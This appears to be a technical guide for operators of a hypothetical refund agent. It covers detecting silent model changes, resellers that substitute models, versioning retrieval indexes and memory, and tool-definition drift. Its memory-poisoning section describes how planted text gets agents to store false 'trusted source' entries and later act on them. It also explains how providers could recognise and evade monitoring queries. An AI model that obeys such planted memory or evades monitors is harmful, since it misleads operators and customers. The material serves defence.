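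A retirement date also makes a strict rule on suspension harder to follow. If the new model fails its payment tests and the old one shuts down on Friday, the retailer can use a different model, let the new one draft refunds for staff to approve, or have staff do all the work. Each option takes preparation, so the operator should start testing when the provider announces the retirement. With 60 days' notice, three weeks of tests and a two-week trial would leave 25 days when the operator could still roll back to the old model.

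## Detecting model changes the provider did not announce

The operator starts the upgrade tests after learning of a new model. If the model behind the fictional refund agent changes but keeps its name, nobody starts them. The operator has only the model's output to work from, but a few cheap statistical tests can show whether that output has shifted.

### How a model changes under the same name

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to models changing over time by giving the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions. The study therefore showed how much successive releases can differ, but it did not show that a fixed release had changed.

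A provider can replace a model's weights without changing its name, or send requests to another model when servers are busy. It can also quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Other changes, such as edits to the system prompt, don't affect the weights. Altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

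Faults in the serving system can have the same effect unintentionally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and a user who reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler, could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

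Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of case from substitution because the provider considers the model unchanged throughout. The provider therefore cannot announce the fault until it finds it.

Tests of a model also miss changes in the product around it. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 did not change the model weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Even hourly tests of Anthropic's API would not have caught them.

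### Comparing answers: Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of text. The auditor needs only the model's answers and a reference. For an open model, the reference can come from the published weights. The refund agent's operator would have to save answers from the hosted model on a day when the agent was working well. The test has four steps:

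1. Send 20 to 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia, and collect about ten answers to each. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, is 1.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Compute *D* = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the new answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two).
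4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recompute *D*, many times over. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a *D* at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two answers match at 12 positions on average when they come from the same collection, and at 9 when they come from different collections. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce a *D* of at least 6, *p* is 0.004, and an auditor who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate reports a change. *D* is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy.

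In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) on 1,000 examples more than half the time, but did not reliably distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than $1.

A 1% false-alarm rate still produces three or four false alarms a year if the operator tests daily. That rate also counts only false alarms caused by random variation. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that two honest providers running the same model can produce measurably different outputs because their software differs.

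### Comparing probabilities: log probability tracking

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues need only send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.

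The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because the other requests that a server processes at the same time affect its arithmetic. The method therefore averages *N* replies, ten in the main experiments, from each period. With *ā*ᵢ as the average log probability of token *i*, and *n* as the number of tokens seen in the replies, the test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(new) − *ā*ᵢ(old)|

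The *p*-value again comes from shuffling. A query unrelated to refunds can reveal a change because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model.

The main restriction is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that responded on the OpenRouter gateway, only 164, or 23%, returned them.

### Watching near-ties: B3IT

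In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

The model gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and at temperature *T* the probability of choosing that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

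Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% probability each, and a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so an answer that used to vary becomes fixed. If one token had started three points ahead, the model would have given the same answer before and after the change at the lower temperature. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in server arithmetic make near-ties behave like ties.

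The auditor finds border inputs by sending one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. In every later check, the auditor samples each of the five three times, for a total of 15 requests.

In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. With only three samples, this rule gives too many false alarms. For an input with two equally likely answers, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. Across five such inputs, 76% of checks would produce at least one false alarm.

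For its experiments, the team instead averaged the difference in answer frequencies over the five inputs. On live services, it reported a change only if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule reduces false alarms but delays the warning by several days.

B3IT works only if the operator can see the first token the model produces. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. An operator whose provider also hides reasoning may have to use Model Equality Testing instead.

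### Measuring sensitivity with TinyChange

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change each method can detect. It makes 58 altered copies of an open model by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights, or deleting some of them. The size of the alteration doubles from one level to the next.

The benchmark scores a method by its AUC, the probability that the method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the first study, of five models, log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. In the later study, of nine models, B3IT scored about 0.9.

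| | Model Equality Testing | Log probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text | Log probabilities | Text at temperature 0, first token visible |
| Query | 20–25 prompts, about 10 answers each | "x", one token, 10 times | 5 border inputs, 3 times each |
| Statistical test | Matching positions, with shuffling | Difference in average log probabilities, with shuffling | Difference in answer frequencies |
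| Smallest change detected on TinyChange | Deletion of half the weights | One fine-tuning step, or deletion of 1 weight in 1,024 | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) |
| Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices | $146 for one answer to each prompt per hour | $0.14 for one request per hour | $2.20 for 15 requests per hour |
| False alarms | Auditor sets the rate, usually 1% or 5% | Auditor sets the rate; unknown for the live alarm rule | Depends on the threshold; unknown on live services |

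The first two costs cover one sample per prompt each hour, so ten fresh samples take ten hours to collect. All the test models had at most 9 billion parameters, and TinyChange does not include quantisation or a changed system prompt. Every method also had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

### What monitoring of commercial services has found

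In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models at nine companies and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Only two of the companies disclosed optimisations that alter the output. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

Log probability tracking followed 189 endpoints hourly for over four months in 2025. It flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. It found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The team had no record of the true changes to check against, so it set a very strict alarm threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

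B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI had announced this change, but an operator who never read the changelog could have missed it.

### Resellers

Resellers have a stronger motive to substitute models because they can charge for an expensive model and forward requests to a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed to match the model they advertised, and price did not predict quality. In a controlled trial, this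 fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain so many mismatches.

A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but their accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) is about auditing that setting.

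An operator who has to use a reseller can compare it with the official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly prompts both services to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and detected most full substitutions among 16 recent models, but for some models a small change in settings also triggered an alarm.

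### What an alarm does not show

These tests detect differences in output, which may not matter for the operator's task. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the change in programming accuracy. Log probability tracking flagged one change that was probably a superficial edit to how the service splits text into tokens. If the refund agent's reply to "x" shifts, its refund decisions might be unaffected, or it might also have started refusing valid claims.

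An alarm also does not show what caused the change. The provider may have replaced the model, a gateway may have added a hidden prompt, or new hardware may round numbers differently.

Identifying the new model is harder still. Fingerprinting matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their scores on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score almost as well on standard tests. Alternatively, the true model may have been missing from the fingerprint library, and GLM-4-9B was only the closest match.

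The absence of an alarm is weak evidence against rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, a B3IT check of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of encountering it.

### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider could send suspected test queries to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A test query that contains only "x" and asks for a one-token reply is easy to recognise. Providers can also block such queries for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid monitoring.

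Operators can make tests harder to recognise by sending them from the agent's normal account, at irregular times, with prompts that resemble real requests. Model Equality Testing is best suited to this because it can use the operator's own prompts, such as anonymised customer messages.

Disguise does not help against a provider that substitutes only some requests at random. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from a quantised model, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of requests needed as

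*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

where ε is the share of requests diverted, *q* is the chance that a diverted answer shows a detectable sign, and δ is the accepted risk of missing the substitution. With a tenth of requests diverted to a 4-bit version of one small model, a good prompt had *q* = 0.42, so about 72 requests were enough for δ = 5%. A poor prompt had *q* = 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate, and was useless. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be strange for the advertised model, since honest changes in settings tend to shift all answers together.

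### What the operator should do after an alarm

Suppose a weekly check of the refund agent's model raises an alarm on 9 June.

1. **Confirm it.** The operator repeats the test with fresh samples and different prompts, and checks its own settings and the provider's changelog. Two independent tests with a 1% false-alarm rate both fail by chance only once in 10,000 times. Repetition does not rule out a harmless cause, such as new hardware.
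2. **Restrict high-risk actions.** If the second test agrees, the operator lowers the agent's refund limit to $50, as in a trial release. Waiting for the full results would leave the $200 limit in force on an untested model.
3. **Rerun the task tests.** The operator uses the same frozen requests as for a planned upgrade. If the agent passes, the operator lifts the restriction and saves new reference answers, because the old ones would keep raising the alarm. If it fails, the restriction stays until the operator has tested a replacement.
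4. **Ask the provider.** A useful report includes the times, the returned model identifiers and the test results. The provider may decline to explain, so the other steps should not wait for its answer.

### Notice, dated versions and proof

A contract can require the provider to give notice before it changes a model. No general rule on hosted models currently requires this. The customer has to negotiate for the clause, and a small retailer may have too little leverage to get it. With such a clause, customers would have learned of the Mistral redirection in advance, but not of Anthropic's serving faults.

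Dated model versions are easier to adopt, because many providers already offer them and the operator only has to specify one. Most of the work comes later, when the provider retires that version and the operator has to move to another. Log probability tracking found no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, which is encouraging but covers only one model. Providers imply that a model with a fixed version name, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, will stay the same, but the name does not prove that it has.

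Cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust that promise. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a digest, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. However, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Hosted models are often much larger. Even at five minutes per proof, if the refund agent made 10,000 model calls a day, the provider would need about 35 machines running around the clock to prove them all.

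TOPLOC, a method from 2025, needs far less computation than a full proof because it checks a compact fingerprint of the model's computation. Hardware attestation is closer to practical use. Using an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% on a busy server and about 15% with a single request at a time. Both safeguards require the provider's cooperation when the model is hosted, but an operator can start saving reference answers today without it.

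## Updating an agent's knowledge and memory

The fictional refund agent will answer differently once someone edits its policy documents or the agent saves a new note, even if its model never changes. The operator holds this stored text and can keep every version of it, so these changes are easier to trace than changes a provider makes to the model. But one edit can leave outdated copies elsewhere, and the agent makes some of the edits itself.

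### What to record for each kind of update

Staff add and revise documents. Software splits them into passages and builds the search index from those passages. The agent writes its own memory notes and, in some systems, skills. A different person or program is responsible for each of these changes, so the records differ.

| Record | Document | Search index | Memory note or skill |
|---|---|---|---|
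| Source | The original file and its owner | The document versions, embedding model and splitting settings | The conversation, web page or tool result behind it |
| Author | The person who wrote the text | The program, and whoever ran it | The agent, with its configuration digest |
| Approval | Policy owner's signature over the digest | Whoever accepted the search tests | The reviewer, or the rule that let it through |
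| Validity | First and last order dates it covers | When it went live and when another replaced it | An expiry or review date |
| Digest | Of the file | Merkle root of the passages, and a digest of the vectors | Of the text |
| Derived text | Passages, and articles that repeat the rule | Cached search results | Later notes, summaries and skills that drew on it |

The last row helps the operator find every copy of a mistake. If a help article gives the wrong deadline and the agent saves that deadline in a customer's notes, correcting the article leaves the note wrong. The operator needs the same links to delete personal data.

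Some memory software already keeps part of this record. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores which agent created each memory, which protocol it arrived through, the agent's trust score at the time, and the memory's modification history. An operator would still have to add an approval and an expiry date.

### Changing the return window

The retailer decides to cut its return window from 30 days to 14 for orders placed on or after 1 September. The head of refunds signs the digest of the new text. The software splits the text into passages, three of which differ from the old version, and links each passage to its parent document.

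The old text cannot simply disappear on 1 September. A customer who ordered on 31 August can return goods until 30 September, so for a month both versions apply, to different orders. The operator gives the old passages an end date of 31 August and the new ones a start date of 1 September, and the search admits a passage only if

valid from ≤ order date ≤ valid to

The software has to apply this test before it ranks the passages. If it picks the top five first and then discards the ones with the wrong dates, there may be nothing left about returns. From October, the operator can take the old passages out of the live index and keep them in the archive.

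Storing the dates helps only if the search uses them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then had nine models respond to ordinary requests. Two systems returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above the current one, although one did so only after the team switched off its default filter. On those two systems, the models took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Filtering out records marked as withdrawn reduced this to zero.

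Telling the models to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the models received the text of both policies without the mark that distinguished them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old rule ranked first because withdrawn policies tended to have more absolute wording, which similarity search ranks higher. They tested memory stores, but the refund agent's document index also ranks by similarity and would probably have the same fault without a filter.

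Other documents may repeat the old rule in different words. In this example, a search finds four help articles that mention 30 days, and an editor replaces the figure in each with a reference to the policy. The operator then builds a new index of 12,003 passages, separate from the old one, and runs the same questions on both.

| Invented test question | Snapshot 41 | Snapshot 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered 1 September, wants to return an unwanted lamp on day 20 | Accept | **Refuse** |
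| Ordered 31 August, same request on day 20 | Accept | Accept |
| Ordered 1 September, reported on arrival that the lamp was broken | Refund | Refund |
| Asks where a parcel is | Delivery status | Delivery status |

Only the first answer should change. The operator should also compare the passages retrieved for a few hundred unrelated questions before and after the update, since a new passage can push a useful one from fifth place to sixth.

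When the tests pass, the operator publishes the index as snapshot 42, with its Merkle root, document list, settings and test results. This changes the index entry in the manifest and the configuration digest *C*. Snapshot 41 remains in storage but is no longer safe to restore, because after 1 September the agent would tell customers they have 30 days to return items when they have only 14. If snapshot 42 is faulty, staff should handle returns until snapshot 43 is ready.

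### Tracing an old answer

A customer who ordered on 3 September complains that the agent's email of 20 September promised a refund until 3 October. The auditor starts from the action record for that email. The record's configuration digest identifies the manifest, which in turn identifies snapshot 42. The record also holds digests of the five retrieved passages, which identify their exact text in the archive. The auditor can then trace each passage to a document version and an approver. An inclusion proof confirms that each passage belonged to snapshot 42.

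The repair depends on what the auditor finds. If the old 30-day passage is among the five, the date filter failed. If the passages are right but a memory note says "customer has 30 days", the note is the likely cause, and the operator should look for similar notes. If neither contains the error, the model probably misread the policy or invented the deadline, and rebuilding the index would not help.

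### When a new model inherits old memory

An agent often keeps its memory after the model that wrote it is replaced. Goyal and Ray (2026) measured the effects of this change in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each, covering direct facts, changes over time, contradictions, multi-step relations and aliases. The answers were random codes, so the models could not know them from training and software could score them exactly. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M.

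They stored each history in four formats:

- the full transcript, which the model reads from start to finish;
- chunks of the transcript, from which a search returns the top eight;
- notes that a model writes in ordinary language within a size limit;
- records in a fixed schema, such as "project A, deadline, value", where the model fills in only the value.

No model writes the first two formats, so they served as controls. With the full transcript, Llama answered 71% of questions correctly and Qwen 91%. With chunks, both scored between 53% and 57%. For the other two formats, Goyal and Ray compared each model's accuracy on its own memory with its accuracy on the other model's.

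| Format | Model reading | Own memory | Other model's memory | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

The two changes for notes nearly cancel, so averaging them would hide a serious loss for anyone moving from Llama to Qwen. The quality of the notes seems to explain the difference. In calibration runs, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. Accuracy did not improve when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, which suggests facts were missing rather than badly phrased.

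A second experiment replaced the embedding model behind the search with a newer version. Re-embedding every chunk raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%, a gain of 11.90 points. With an index of half old and half new vectors, accuracy rose only 4.96 points. Vectors from the two versions are not comparable, but both are lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database reports no error. The refund agent's operator should therefore build the new index beside the old one and switch only when the new one is complete.

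The third experiment tested whether inherited memory could be repaired to reach 90% of the accuracy the new model had with its own memory. Rewriting notes without the original history failed in all 48 cases, in both directions. With the history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded in none, because every attempt reached its output limit before finishing. Re-embedding chunks worked in all 96 cases for about $0.013 each, and rebuilding the fixed-schema records also worked in all 96, at almost no cost.

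Goyal and Ray also estimated where information was lost. About 80% of the shortfall from perfect accuracy with notes arose when the model wrote them, while 81% of the shortfall with chunks arose in the search. An operator who sees worse answers after an upgrade should therefore check what the agent stored and retrieved before blaming the new model.

They had set four tests in advance, each of whether an effect exceeded five points. The loss from a half-migrated index and the advantage of repairing from the original history passed. The average loss from swapping the writer of notes did not pass, and neither did the difference in that loss between notes and the fixed schema.

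These results come from two small models and scripted histories. The schema also had an advantage, since Goyal and Ray designed it around the same event fields as the test data, whereas a real customer's complaint may not fit any field. The search was basic, with no second stage to reorder its results. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to a large commercial model, but repair failed because a model of any size cannot recover a fact that its predecessor left out if no other copy exists.

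Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, found a similar pattern with GPT and Claude models. At session 30 of 50, they replaced the model that maintained the memory. Systems that searched stored text lost almost nothing. Memories that a model kept rewriting sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. One lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than an identical run without the swap.

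This is a reason to keep the refund agent's original conversations for as long as privacy rules allow, and to test its old notes with the new model before the switch. A quick check of 20 questions can rule out an obviously bad migration, but it is too small to approve one. In Goyal and Ray's data, scores from such a check differed from the full score by about 10 points on average.

### Reliability as memory accumulates

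Memory can also get worse while the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems on generated conversations in six settings, such as project decisions and personal budgets. They measured three kinds of decline over 50 sessions: facts that disappeared from memory, stored facts that the agent missed among similar entries, and changed facts for which it gave an old value. The table gives some of their results with GPT-6-luna.

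| Memory system | Facts lost | Accuracy lost among similar entries | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeated consolidation | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Systems that kept everything tended to return outdated values. Those that condensed their memory tracked changes better but lost facts that had never changed. Self-managed notes look best here, but they lost 76% of the facts with the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

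The decline was hard to notice from the replies. When the agent searched the raw history, it rarely said it didn't know and increasingly gave another person's value instead. Accuracy was even lower when the agent had to use the information in a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", and most of the wrong drafts looked complete. The refund agent's operator should therefore test memory with realistic refund requests rather than direct questions such as "What language does this customer prefer?"

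Accumulated memory can affect compliance as well as accuracy. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that, with no attacker involved, office assistants and tool-using agents broke rules more often with memory than without it, and that the rate rose as memory grew. Shuffling the material did not remove the effect, so it came from the accumulated content rather than its order. An operator can watch for this by running the same monthly tests with the current memory and with an empty one.

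### How false text enters

An attacker can plant text that the agent stores and later treats as fact. For example, a supplier's product terms in a document index could falsely promise refunds without a return. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes *AgentPoison*, a 2024 attack that succeeded at least 80% of the time after altering less than 0.1% of the store, which would be fewer than 12 of the refund agent's passages. The attack assumed direct access to the store.

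Attacks on memory that an agent writes itself need no such access. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways outside text can end up in that memory. The agent may obey an instruction in the text to remember something, save the text because its own instructions say to keep useful facts, include the text when summarizing a long conversation, or turn a task that involved the text into a skill.

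The design of an agent's memory greatly affects how often false entries are stored and later used. With the same model, false entries reached memory in 67% of attempts on the Hermes agent and 34% on OpenClaw. Once stored, they influenced a later session in 65% of cases on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it calls a tool to do so.

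Other experiments also found high rates:

- Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, got false memories into GPT-5.5 in up to 99.8% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 that aimed to change its actions. In tests with a separate memory manager, the whole attack changed later conversations as intended in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.
- Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory and model. The false content persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%.
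- *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of responses across ten agents. Text from tools and other agents did more damage than text from users, so the courier's tracking results deserve at least as much suspicion as a customer's message.

These rates apply only after the attacker's text reaches the agent. Test conditions may also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of a 2025 study that reported storing false records over 95% of the time. Attempts also occur outside the laboratory. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and all came from legitimate businesses seeking promotion. Microsoft did not measure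 how many attempts succeeded.

### Provenance, quarantine and rollback

Provenance, the record of where a text came from, lets the operator limit trust according to origin. Judging trust by content alone is unsafe because an attacker can write confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* takes the lower of two scores:

trust = min(trust in the origin, trust in the content)

A polished claim that scores 0.9 for content but comes from an unknown web page with a source score of 0.2 gets 0.2 overall. Any summary or note that repeats the claim also has to keep the low score, or the agent would make the claim seem more trustworthy by rewriting it. Provenance checks cannot catch a false statement from a trusted supplier or an outdated policy from the retailer itself.

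Quarantine keeps a new entry out of use until someone approves it. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, hides pending entries from every search, but approval is off by default. Reviewers can still approve plausible false entries, and automatic filters miss many of them. The filter with the best overall balance in tests by Dash and colleagues caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience.

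Rolling back to an earlier snapshot removes everything written since, including good entries. It works only if the operator knows when the false entry arrived and still has an older copy. The alternative is to remove only the false entries. Agents asked to do this in the *MemSecBench* tests removed the false content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% of cases did they also keep all the memories they should have.

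Removing entries by source is more promising. The developer of *memorywire* planted 30 false entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it, on a scale where doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a detector that examined only content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove a false instruction embedded in a genuine entry without destroying the entry, so a person has to separate the two. The test was small, and the developer built both the tool and the benchmark.

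### Approving what the agent writes

Each note or skill the agent saves is a change event. The operator can approve every change beforehand, approve only those that widen the agent's authority, or review changes after the agent has freely made them.

Having a person approve every memory write gives the most protection, because nothing unreviewed can influence a customer's case, but it is slow. If one in ten of the refund agent's 2,000 daily conversations produces a note, and each note takes 30 seconds to check, a staff member spends 100 minutes a day checking them. After hundreds of harmless notes about language preferences, that person may stop reading carefully. *memorywire* can learn to approve patterns that the reviewer always accepts, but an attacker could submit harmless notes until their pattern is approved, then a malicious note that fits it.

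*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots that keep learning should need approval only for changes that widen their authority. The agent may learn freely within a fixed boundary, and the system logs each change. Anything beyond the boundary, such as a new kind of action, needs the operator's signature. A program outside the model enforces the boundary by checking the effect of each proposed action. This lets the agent improve without waiting for approval, and staff see only the most important requests. The boundary holds only if the program assesses effects correctly, which Qin and colleagues call an open problem for unrestricted actions. They disclose that they built the system they use as their main example.

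This rule has a gap for the refund agent. The note "customer always gets full refunds" adds no permission and leaves the $200 limit in place, but it could lead the agent to pay invalid claims within that limit for months. The operator should therefore also require approval for any note about money, eligibility or identity checks.

Reviewing notes after they are saved takes the least effort and causes no delay. It suits notes that do little harm if wrong, such as a preferred language, and it can reveal patterns that reviewers miss when they approve notes one at a time, such as 40 similar notes from one source. But a false note saved at 9:00 can affect a refund at 9:05, before anyone reviews it. A reviewer who randomly samples 10 of the day's 200 notes also has only a 5% chance of seeing any particular one.

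Combining these approaches is practical if most notes have a fixed form. The refund agent could save language and contact preferences by choosing from a list, and these entries could be reviewed afterwards. It would send any free-text note to a person for review before using it. This gives an attacker less room to insert a rule, and Goyal and Ray's results suggest that fixed-form records would also survive a model upgrade better.

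Skills need stricter treatment because the agent follows them as procedures. Dash and colleagues warn that some agents treat every error-free run as confirmation that a skill works, so later revisions build on a bad step instead of removing it. Skills are usually far fewer than notes, so it is feasible to test and approve each version and list its digest in the manifest. Qin and colleagues propose that each skill also declare the effects it needs. A skill for summarising cases could then go live once it passes its tests, while one that emails a whole list of customers would need the head of refunds' signature, even though the agent already has permission to send email.

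## Approving and checking changes to tools

When the courier rewords the definition of its tracking tool, the hypothetical refund agent soon starts using the new wording, even though nobody at the retailer has changed any code. The retailer can easily detect such edits by comparing each tool definition with the copy it approved. A change in what a tool does is harder to detect if the definition stays the same.

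### How an agent learns about a tool

Under MCP, the agent's software acts as a client and sends a tools/list request to each tool server. The server replies with a definition of every tool it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, defines the input format as an input schema, which lists the fields a call may contain and the type of each. A definition may also contain a display title, icons, an output schema for the results, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must not trust the annotations unless they trust the server.

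A tool definition has no field for a version, digest or signature, and the server may change its list of tools at any time. The specification recommends but does not require that servers supporting change notices send one when the list changes, and only subscribed clients receive it. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the previous one.

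The revision of 28 July 2026 introduced the subscription. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that each tool list must now also specify how long clients may reuse it. The specification's example allows five minutes, during which an agent could work from an outdated definition. Older servers still use the older method to announce changes, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the specification sets no date for retiring old protocol versions.

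The official registry, where developers publish servers, requires a version string for each server (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility*), but that string covers the server as a whole. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of them. Operators can therefore see what a definition contained last month only if they kept a copy.

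### Which changes a digest detects

| Change | Invented example | Does a digest detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The courier adds a tool that redirects parcels | Yes, if the operator also pins the list of tools |
| Altered description | The tracking tool's description gains "always call this before a refund" | Yes, if the digest covers the description |
| Altered input or output format | The email tool accepts a new "bcc" field | Yes for input; for output, only if the definition includes an output schema |
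| Altered behaviour, same definition | The tracking tool starts to report damaged parcels as "delivered" | No |

A digest of only part of a tool's definition gives false assurance. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) tested the scanner mcp-scan, whose digest covered only the tool's description. The scanner gave no warning when their test server added a field to a tool's input.

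A new field can undermine a safety rule even when every old call still works. In version 0.1.35, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added a field that lets the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets each command. A safety rule written for one shell may not hold in another. A changed default can also alter what the same call does. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent two versions of GitHub's server the same request to create a repository, without specifying whether it should be private. Version 1.3 requested a public repository and version 1.4 a private one.

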